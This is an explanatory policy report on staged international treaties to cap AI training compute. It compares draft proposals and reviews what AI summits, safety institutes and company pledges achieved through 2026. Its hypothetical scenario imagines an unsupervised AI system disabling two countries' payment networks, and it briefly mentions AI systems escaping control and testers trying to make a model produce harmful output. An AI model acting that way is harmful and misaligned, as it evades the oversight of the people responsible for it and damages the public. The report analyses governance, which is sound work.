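# Staged International Agreements on AI Capabilities: Do They Outlast the Pressure That Produces Them?

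## What is a staged agreement, and what is a window of pressure?

A staged agreement is an international agreement whose parties take on obligations in a planned order, with later obligations depending on time, conditions or further consent. Governments have used staged agreements for nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and peace settlements, usually because they could not agree on everything at once. Several researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI). States would first hold talks and disclose information, then set up joint bodies and inspections, and only at the end accept binding limits on the AI systems that anyone in their territory may build.

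The difficulty with staged agreements is timing. Governments tend to sign when something has frightened them, and the easier obligations come first. The harder ones fall due years later, when the fear may have faded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They suggest less demanding actions now and "more substantial steps as political will increases", a plan that works only if political will does increase.

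The United States and China took some small first steps in autumn 2026, none of which limits the AI systems either country may train. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The plans also include a direct channel for serious AI incidents and an exchange of testing practices (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same week Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

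### The parts of a staged agreement

Suppose two fictional countries, Arden and Belmont, have the world's strongest AI industries. Arden is a year ahead, and it and its allies refuse to sell Belmont their best chips. One April, an unsupervised AI system shuts down the payment networks of both countries for four days. By June, the two governments have signed a treaty with three steps.

| Step | What the parties must do | When it takes effect |
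|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare every large data centre and announce each big training run in advance | On 1 September, unless the parties stop it |
| 2 | Admit inspectors to the declared data centres | When the treaty's technical office finds that its inspection method catches hidden training runs in trials |
| 3 | Keep all training below a ceiling | When the parties agree on the height of the ceiling, in talks that open in the third year |

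The technical office is a joint institution, which is a standing body with its own staff and tasks that the parties run together. Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Here, the parties rely on the declarations, the inspectors and whatever each side can see by satellite.

Arden and its allies suspend the chip ban in return for Belmont's signature. The treaty contains a snapback, a procedure that restores suspended sanctions without a new vote in favour, so any one ally can bring the ban back by reporting a serious breach. It also contains a sunset clause, which ends an obligation on a set date. In this treaty, the duty to announce training runs ends after ten years.

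The exit clause lets either Arden or Belmont leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, a formula common in arms control. The right notice period depends on whom it is meant to protect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, because a member needs time to react if an outsider starts building a rival data centre, and the fastest such construction so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues recommend twelve, so that the others have time to see the leaver's chips removed or disabled.

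### Automatic, conditional and negotiated steps

Step 1 in the table is an automatic step, which takes effect on a fixed date unless the parties stop it. Step 2 is a conditional step, which takes effect when a named body finds that a stated condition has been met. Step 3 is a negotiated step, which takes effect only if the parties reach a new agreement.

The difference between automatic, negotiated and conditional steps matters most once governments have lost enthusiasm for the agreement. A government that has changed its mind must act openly to stop an automatic step, but it can stop a negotiated one just by delaying. If the step is conditional, governments argue about the body that judges whether the condition has been met, and about who sits on it.

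Finke compares similar triggers for loosening an agreement. He rates a fixed date high on verifiability, because everyone can tell when it has arrived, but low on accuracy, because the danger may not have changed by then. He rates safety progress, as judged by experts, high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. It is also open to manipulation. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the letter of a condition, and if the condition were an absence of AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents. These ratings are Finke's own qualitative judgments, but the trade-off between verifiability and accuracy should also hold for triggers that tighten an agreement.

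Finke's own subject is the relaxation condition, which loosens an agreement's limits once it is met. Arden and Belmont might agree to raise their ceiling once researchers can reliably explain why a model behaves as it does. Such a plan can reverse the usual order by imposing the limit at the start and removing it in stages, so that the burdensome obligation takes effect while governments are still alarmed.

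Real drafts combine conditional and negotiated steps. Under the treaty text of Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could take the conditional step of changing a training limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it, which would make it a negotiated step.

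Environmental diplomacy's version of the negotiated step is the framework convention and protocol. The convention is a general treaty that sets aims and meetings, and separate treaties, called protocols, follow with the binding limits. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, notes that framework conventions have no legal definition or fixed model, though they typically contain objectives, broad commitments and a system of governance. The glossary of InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, defines a protocol as a separate agreement that parties must sign and ratify in its own right. Belmont could therefore join a framework convention on AI and attend every meeting without ever accepting the protocol that contains the ceiling.

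### How a window of pressure closes

A window of pressure is a limited period in which a crisis, an incident, public alarm or outside force makes governments accept commitments they would otherwise refuse. The nuclear fears of the 1960s are the usual model. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. According to Finke, fears this strong made states willing to admit international nuclear inspectors, a degree of outside control that was unprecedented at the time.

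Windows of pressure close in several ways. The most obvious is that alarm fades as Arden's payment networks work again, no second attack comes, and voters turn to other things. The first step of an agreement may even speed this up, since a public that sees data centres being declared can conclude that the problem is being handled.

A government may also change. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden, and gave notice of withdrawal again when Trump returned to office.

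Sanctions are a third source of pressure, but lifting them removes much of it. Belmont signed partly to get chips. Once it has them, the third-year ceiling offers it nothing new, and only the snapback preserves some of the earlier pressure.

One side may also gain strength. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, citing the changed situation and new threats from terrorists and smaller states.

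Shifts of this kind create a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make even a sincere promise believable because it will later have reason to break it. In June, Belmont wants a ceiling because it is behind and a ceiling would stop Arden from pulling further ahead. Three years later, with the chips that the treaty let it buy, Belmont may have drawn level and expect to take the lead, and the same ceiling would then keep it from doing so. Arden can foresee this in June, so it will trust Belmont's promise less and may promise less in return.

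Better verification does not remove the problem, because inspectors can report that Belmont has broken the ceiling but cannot give it a reason to comply. Finke expects reputation to be the main thing holding great powers to an agreement unless states can switch off each other's AI facilities. He is unsure how much reputation will matter if countries with advanced AI gain little from trading with the rest. Scher and colleagues mention devices that would take the choice away, such as kill switches that each side could trigger in the other's data centres, but leave them out of their draft. The draft instead requires a state to surrender or disable large chip clusters before leaving. A state would have to fulfil that duty just when it had decided that the treaty no longer served it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation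 Treaty.

### Why proposed limits count computing operations

A treaty could in principle limit what AI systems are able to do. Scher and colleagues would prefer that, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before it is trained. So their proposal, like most of its kind, limits an input. That input is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the numerical values inside a model while feeding it data. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

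A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip (a processor designed mainly for this kind of arithmetic). It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that speed, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

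A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission and test the model. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until the next administration revoked the order.

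Heim and Koessler give practical reasons for using training compute as the measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out the computers can confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks ability reasonably well, since models' errors decrease in a fairly regular way as training compute increases. The largest training runs are so expensive that only a few companies can carry them out, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

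Chips help too, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 cost of sixteen H100s, a faster Nvidia model, at about $500,000. They calculate that these chips would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which their draft bans training. Inspectors can therefore leave small owners alone and watch the big sites.

There are serious objections to a treaty ceiling on training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, and proposes using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A treaty ceiling would use compute to make that decision. The argument for a ceiling is that parties have nothing better they can measure in advance. This is a real argument, but a weaker one than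 the argument for using compute as a filter.

Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute when they wrote. But they also report that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A treaty that ignored those later stages would give developers a reason to move their work there, and Scher and colleagues set a separate ceiling for them.

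A fixed threshold also makes more work for inspectors every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

### What counts as lasting

Staged agreements can last in more than one sense, and most cases fit one of four outcomes. An agreement may deepen, meaning that the parties take on the later, heavier obligations. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in emissions, but the Montreal Protocol that followed did. An agreement may also survive without deepening, like the Biological Weapons Convention, whose review conferences have added only non-binding measures since 1975. It may survive only on paper, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did when Russia suspended its participation while the treaty was still in force. Or it may end, as New START since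 has. Because an agreement's outcome can change over time, any assessment of it should specify the year.

An agreement's survival is different from its effectiveness, which is whether it changed what the parties did. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted a violation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 collapsed after Japan gave notice to terminate it, but by then it had obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

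An AI agreement could pass one test and fail the other without anybody cheating. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that rate held for four years and the treaty stayed in force, a training run just below Arden and Belmont's ceiling would produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much compute at the start.

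## What staged agreements on AI have been proposed?

Most published plans for restraining AI by treaty include a cap on training compute or a power to stop dangerous training. Some would require states to accept the cap from the first day, and others only at the end of a long diplomatic process. A few plans would create joint institutions without setting any limit.

### Six stages towards a halt

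Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed plan. Their treaty would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. In an appendix, they sketch how the United States and China might get from today's politics to such a treaty, and call the sketch "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

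The path has six stages. In the first, the two heads of state declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI and will not be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Both governments start tracking chips and fund early research on verification. Stage two adds a secure line between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs. Each side also gives the other a confidential yearly report on what its most consequential systems can do, what hardware they run on, and where the data centres are. In stage three, the governments negotiate the treaty's limits and test ways of checking what a chip is computing. The treaty takes effect in stage four. Stage five is for solving the problems that made the halt necessary, and in stage six the world builds superintelligence safely.

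Nearly all of the treaty's major restrictions begin in stage four, which bans large training runs, moves chips to monitored buildings and restricts AI research. Nothing in the first two stages requires a company to stop what it is doing. The appendix gives no date or condition for moving from one stage to the next, so governments have to negotiate each move, and the result depends on what they want at the time. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the same treaty, mentions some developments that could make them want to go further, none of which negotiators can schedule: a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers.

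Once in force, the treaty would regulate training runs by how much compute they use. A developer could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to report its code, data and expected compute, use only methods on an approved list, and get the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anything larger would be illegal. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses, and set them low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban runs as large as some that companies have already completed. People could keep using existing models, but any further training of them would have to stay under 10²³ FLOP.

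Two joint bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sets policy, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term. The technical body tracks chips, tests models and proposes new thresholds. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other states may join the treaty and recommend amendments, but only the council can adopt them. The council must also call a review conference every three years.

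Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it makes the limits equally hard to tighten. Better methods make a fixed ceiling less restrictive, so either government could weaken the halt by refusing to lower the ceiling. The draft partly addresses this by restricting research that would make training much cheaper. Inspectors might struggle to enforce that restriction, since research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and on the fact that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

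Some steps within the treaty have dates, unlike the steps leading up to it. Authorities must first find and register large groups of chips. They measure each group in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its speed.

| Size of chip cluster (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time the smallest such cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
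| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each group's deadline falls about when its smallest cluster could first complete a banned training run. The match is imperfect, since a cluster of 9,000 chips, just under the first cut-off, could finish such a run in less than two days, but its deadline is day 10. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect, which would narrow the gap. Much of the work for the first automatic step would then fall in the voluntary period before it.

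A state can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but the remaining members may still take what the draft calls Protective Actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These begin with trade restrictions and visa bans and extend, as a last resort, to targeted cyber or military strikes. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the halt, such as a years-long record of success in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but they leave the exact conditions open.

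### A pause that safety institutes trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would agree now to stop later if AI safety institutes find that they should. These institutes are government organisations that test advanced models. Britain, the United States, Japan and several others had set them up by early 2025.

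The institutes would choose a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve. A developer above the threshold would have to give public evaluators access during training, at intervals the institutes approve. The evaluators could examine the model's internals as well as its answers. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its development paused.

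Pausing is the difficult step in this proposal, but it needs no second treaty because governments promise to pause when they sign the first. A government that later changes its mind must either break that promise or influence the verdict on whether a pause is required.

Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the threshold, and the earlier proposals they review differ widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, with a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review it. The campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Some proposals set more than one threshold. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it for everyone above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues want no exemption for an international laboratory, so a jointly run project would face the same audits as a company.

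The treaty depends heavily on how good the tests are. The UK institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Test results are therefore less conclusive for strong models, which is where the treaty needs them most.

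The recommendations also leave it unclear who bears the burden of proof. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk. In the next, states pause development if the institutes determine that it does. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be, the first rule would make the developer wait until it has made its case, while the second would let training continue until somebody proves danger. Scholefield and colleagues would allow institutes to demand a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that risks stay below a set level. This suggests that they lean towards the first rule, but a treaty would have to make that explicit.

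The other difficulty is that the institutes judging the models belong to national governments. An institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, in which case members would have to accept one another's results. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. In the story of Arden and Belmont, Arden's own officials would decide whether Arden's leading company had to stop, and Belmont would have to believe them. Scholefield and colleagues think an international body might help reduce suspicion by carrying out inspections, but they leave enforcement to the states. Their list of provisions contains no withdrawal procedure.

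They write that people may react only to evidence of concrete harm, and that companies should therefore have to report AI incidents well before any treaty exists. Such reports would build the case for an agreement and might also leave governments better prepared to act during a period of pressure.

### Limits first, conditions for lifting them later

Finke proposes reversing the order of the 1985 ozone convention, which put off cuts while governments did research. He thinks AI moves too fast for such a delay, so he would impose a compute ceiling on the first day and decide later what would justify raising it.

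Finke recommends that the parties set up a new organisation after signing and give it up to five years to propose relaxation conditions. The conditions must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe damage to society, and they take effect only if the parties accept them. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two more years or let it end. Finke does not want the organisation to decide alone, because its conditions could be too lax for some members or too strict for others.

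He assumes the agreement is signed at a favourable moment, when China and all the NATO members join and their governments fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He also assumes that some states with weaker AI industries stay outside, which is his main reason for allowing withdrawal at all. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. His four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a survey by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau.

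Finke graded seven ways of ending or loosening an agreement against four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty (the freedom a member keeps), and precedent (the record of similar conditions in past treaties).

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
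| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both research on AI safety and society's ability to withstand AI's effects. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it has little precedent. He expects governments in his scenario to care most about accuracy and next about sovereignty, so he combines several options. In the combined design, the parties agree to specify conditions about preparedness later, a time limit forces the decision, and a member can leave in an emergency.

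A preparedness condition is hard to write well. Finke describes a 2025 experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as meeting its condition would have raised its ceiling while the danger remained.

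The time limit creates a different weakness. Finke warns that companies which expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse can use the waiting period to prepare for a burst of development, and that anyone who wants to influence the decision knows when to apply pressure. The same is true of his own plan. Suppose Belmont wants to end the ceiling in year five. It can reject every condition the organisation proposes and then refuse the extension, and the ceiling disappears without Belmont breaking any promise. Under the treaty of Scher and colleagues, Belmont would have to announce its departure and give up its large chip clusters. Finke mentions a variant in which a chosen group of members could approve the conditions for everyone. Belmont would lose its veto if it were outside that group, but a country with one of the two strongest AI industries would hardly agree to be left out.

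Finke secures the limit while alarm is high, but the limit may come up for renewal when alarm is low. This may still be a good trade, because five years of a working ceiling are better than five years of talks about one, provided that members comply and don't stockpile the compute they save for later use.

### A framework convention with the limits in a protocol

Researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, prefer a more gradual model, such as that of the United Nations conventions on climate change and organised crime. Their *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes that states first agree on a general objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI, and a set of principles. The convention would create a conference of the parties, the regular meeting of member states, and little else.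 The researchers advise leaving any other institutions to later protocols so that states can reach agreement quickly.

One proposal lists nine possible protocols. Three would spread the benefits of AI through wider access, global public goods and income sharing. Four address risks, including military use and the concentration of power, and the last two cover how humanity makes decisions about advanced AI. Under the proposal, states would negotiate the public safety protocol early because the harm could be extreme and come within a few years. A core group of states could adopt it first, but it would eventually have to apply everywhere.

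The safety protocol divides AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible risk need no common rules. Those with manageable risk need a licence, which national authorities may issue if they follow global standards. Only an international joint laboratory may develop systems in the third tier, whose risk is higher but still tolerable. Nobody may develop systems in the fourth tier until adequate safety measures exist. A scientific commission would assess the risks, a political council would set the boundaries between tiers, an agency would write the standards and check compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

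Once a state has ratified this protocol, the restrictions on a type of system change when its assessed risk changes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that when scientists disagree about the risk, regulators should rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, which gives developers a motive to improve the science. Their plan is clearer on this point than the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

But a state could join the convention, as Belmont might, and never ratify the protocol. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work on framework conventions Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend naming the protocols in the convention itself, with timetables for negotiating them. They also recommend deciding at the start how to verify compliance and which institution will be responsible for it. A timetable cannot produce an agreement, but it would make delay visible. Cass-Beggs and colleagues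 hope to move faster by postponing institutions. Creating them early would sacrifice some of that speed, but members would have inspectors and a budget in place before the hard negotiation.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that commitments to share the profits of AI are easier to get before anyone has earned those profits, because no one yet has much to give up. The same reasoning is an argument against waiting to set limits. A government that does not know whether its companies will lead in three years has more reason to accept limits than one whose companies have just taken the lead. The plan leaves both profit-sharing and limits to later protocols, when the winners may already be known.

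The components that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose do not include withdrawal terms. Such terms would matter more for the protocol than for the convention, since leaving a convention that only requires members to attend meetings and state good intentions changes little.

### Joint institutions before limits

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with national regulation. Companies would first notify their government of the largest training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and might eventually need permission to start. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would grow out of cooperation between safety institutes. It would develop in phases, starting with joint testing of models, then common safeguards worked out at AI summits, and then monitoring and trial inspections of data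 centres.

A companion agreement would give countries an incentive to follow the agency's safeguards, because only those that did could import the most advanced chips. This conditional step can work as long as a handful of firms in cooperating countries make the best chips, but a country that learned to make its own would lose its reason to comply.

The same plan includes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would work with companies to build the most advanced AI. The project would start as a pilot, grow depending on the results, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries come in the fifth and final phase. By then the allies would have pooled their chips and researchers, and a rival such as China would be negotiating from further behind than it is now. The rival might settle for a share of the benefits, or it might equally refuse, concluding that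 a limit would make its inferiority permanent. The plan allows years or decades for these phases and relies on existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes.

Some countries would rather not wait for the United States or China. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call these countries bridge powers, meaning mid-sized economies with real strengths in AI but no chance of matching the leaders alone. By their count, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A bridge power can buy American or Chinese systems and become dependent on a seller who may restrict access or copy sensitive data, or it can hold back and fall behind.

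One proposal is a partnership that would pool computing capacity, researchers and data to build advanced models, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The case for pooling rests on cost, since the hardware for a leading training cluster cost about $3 billion in 2025 and could exceed $20 billion by 2028. Europe already plans five large AI centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each. Talent may be easier to find, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

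The partnership is a joint institution, but its purpose is to put another competitor at the front rather than to move towards a limit. Abecassis and colleagues say that advanced models would give bridge powers "valuable cards" in future negotiations over AI, so a later agreement might include them as equals. That agreement might also be harder to reach, because it would need the consent of one more party and would curb that party's project. Among the other plans, the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues would stop the partnership from training advanced models, and CIGI's protocol would allow risky development in only one laboratory, under global control. Finke sees the creation of a global project as a possible reason to loosen limits, but a partnership without the United States and China would not be global.

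Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a shorter sequence of three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second step needs the consent of competitors, and the third needs the consent of governments. Because a company can take the first step without a treaty, no treaty prevents the company from reversing it.

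### Where each plan leaves the costly step

The table sorts the steps by what makes them happen after the first signature. It lists the path to the treaty in Scher and colleagues' plan separately from the treaty itself.

| Plan | Automatic steps | Conditional steps | Negotiated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, path to the treaty | None | None | Every stage, including the halt to large training runs |
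| Scher and colleagues, treaty in force | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; registration of chips from day 1 to year 2 | Emergency changes to thresholds, for thirty days | Lasting changes to thresholds; end of the halt |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above the threshold | Pause for a model that institutes judge too dangerous | None listed |
| Finke | Ceiling from the first day; expiry after five years | Each rise in the ceiling | Choice of relaxation conditions; two-year extension |
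| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Conference of the parties | Restrictions by risk tier, once the protocol is in force | The safety protocol itself |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | None fixed by date | Access to advanced chips | Agreements with adversaries |
| Abecassis and colleagues | None | None | The partnership; no limit planned |
| Amodei | None | None | Pace of progress among companies; global cooperation |

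MIRI's six stages, CIGI's convention and Amodei's sequence all leave the step that requires sacrifices to be negotiated later. The allied project also leaves a limit on rivals to later negotiation.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, and Finke's agreement both require governments to commit to the difficult step when they first sign. These plans need stronger pressure at the start, because a government must accept the pause or the ceiling before any joint body has shown that it works. Once the pressure fades, a government that regrets signing the treaty has to dispute a finding by experts, possibly its own, whereas a government that regrets Finke's agreement can wait for the fifth year.

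The treaty text of Scher and colleagues could belong to either group. If the United States and China work through the six stages, they reach the halt late and by negotiation. If a crisis struck first, they could sign the finished draft at once, and its ban would apply as soon as it entered into force. MIRI does not particularly expect governments to go straight to a ban without the earlier stages, but Scher and colleagues want measures ready for when leaders are prepared to act. A text written in advance would save some of the time that negotiators would otherwise spend drafting as the alarm faded.

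## What has political pressure produced on AI so far, and what has lasted?

Governments have had two periods of alarm about AI, in 2023 and 2024 and again in 2026, and had no treaty ready in either. Neither period has produced an international limit on training. Both produced weaker measures, including summits, testing institutes, talks between the United States and China, and promises by companies. Enough time has passed to see what happened to the commitments of 2023 and 2024 once attention moved on, but those of 2026 are still taking shape.

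### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Warnings, more than accidents, caused the alarm about AI in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration imposed no obligations, but the signatories agreed to meet again and backed a shared scientific report on the risks. Britain and the United States also used the occasion to announce their safety institutes.

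The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went a little further. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work out common thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign. Common thresholds would have been a natural second step, because governments can hardly cap a danger before they agree how much of it is too much, but no later summit has adopted any.

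France devoted much of its AI Action Summit in February 2025 to investment and public uses of AI. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. A year later, at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the United States and China both signed a text that relies on voluntary initiatives.

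The summit series has survived by changing its subject, and it now competes with other meetings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discusses several of these, including a United Nations summit on AI's benefits and China's own World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Governments that want to be seen discussing AI have many places to do so, none of which requires them to accept limits.

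### Safety institutes under new names

In November 2024, AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU's AI Office held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco. China was not a member. Within about a year, the network and its most prominent members had dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December.

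The work continued at CAISI, which has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the US-China talks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models. An executive order of June 2026 gave it a role in a new classified testing process led by the national security agencies. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

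CAISI is still weak. It can recommend but not forbid, and it is under political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the executive order into effect. Under a treaty like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose, institutes like CAISI would decide when a company must pause, and they would need far more independence than CAISI has.

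The network has no power over its members either. National offices use it to compare methods and test models together, but it cannot inspect anyone. This limited role probably made it easier to keep.

### Promises by companies

The companies' promises had the weakest protection because the companies could rewrite them themselves. Seven American companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would have their systems tested before release, and the Seoul commitments followed ten months later.

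Anthropic made the most specific promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is the commitment problem in a company instead of a state. In 2023 the promise was easy for Anthropic to make, because no model was close to the point at which the company would have had to stop. By 2026 that point was nearer, and stopping alone would have meant falling behind rivals that continued. Seven months after the company dropped the promise, its chief executive called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. The two positions are consistent, since a company that will not stop alone has good reason to want an arrangement in which everyone slows down.

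Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. Whether its new policy breaks them depends on where Anthropic sets its threshold for intolerable risk. The Seoul text lets each company choose that threshold, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

### One meeting in Geneva, one sentence in Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never held a second round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue on the subject.

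The Asia Society mainly blames how the two governments staffed the talks. A technology director from the National Security Council and an acting special envoy from the State Department led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania. None of these offices could test a model or decide what a company could release. When the US administration changed, the people left, the envoy's post disappeared, and no remaining institution had a reason to continue the talks.

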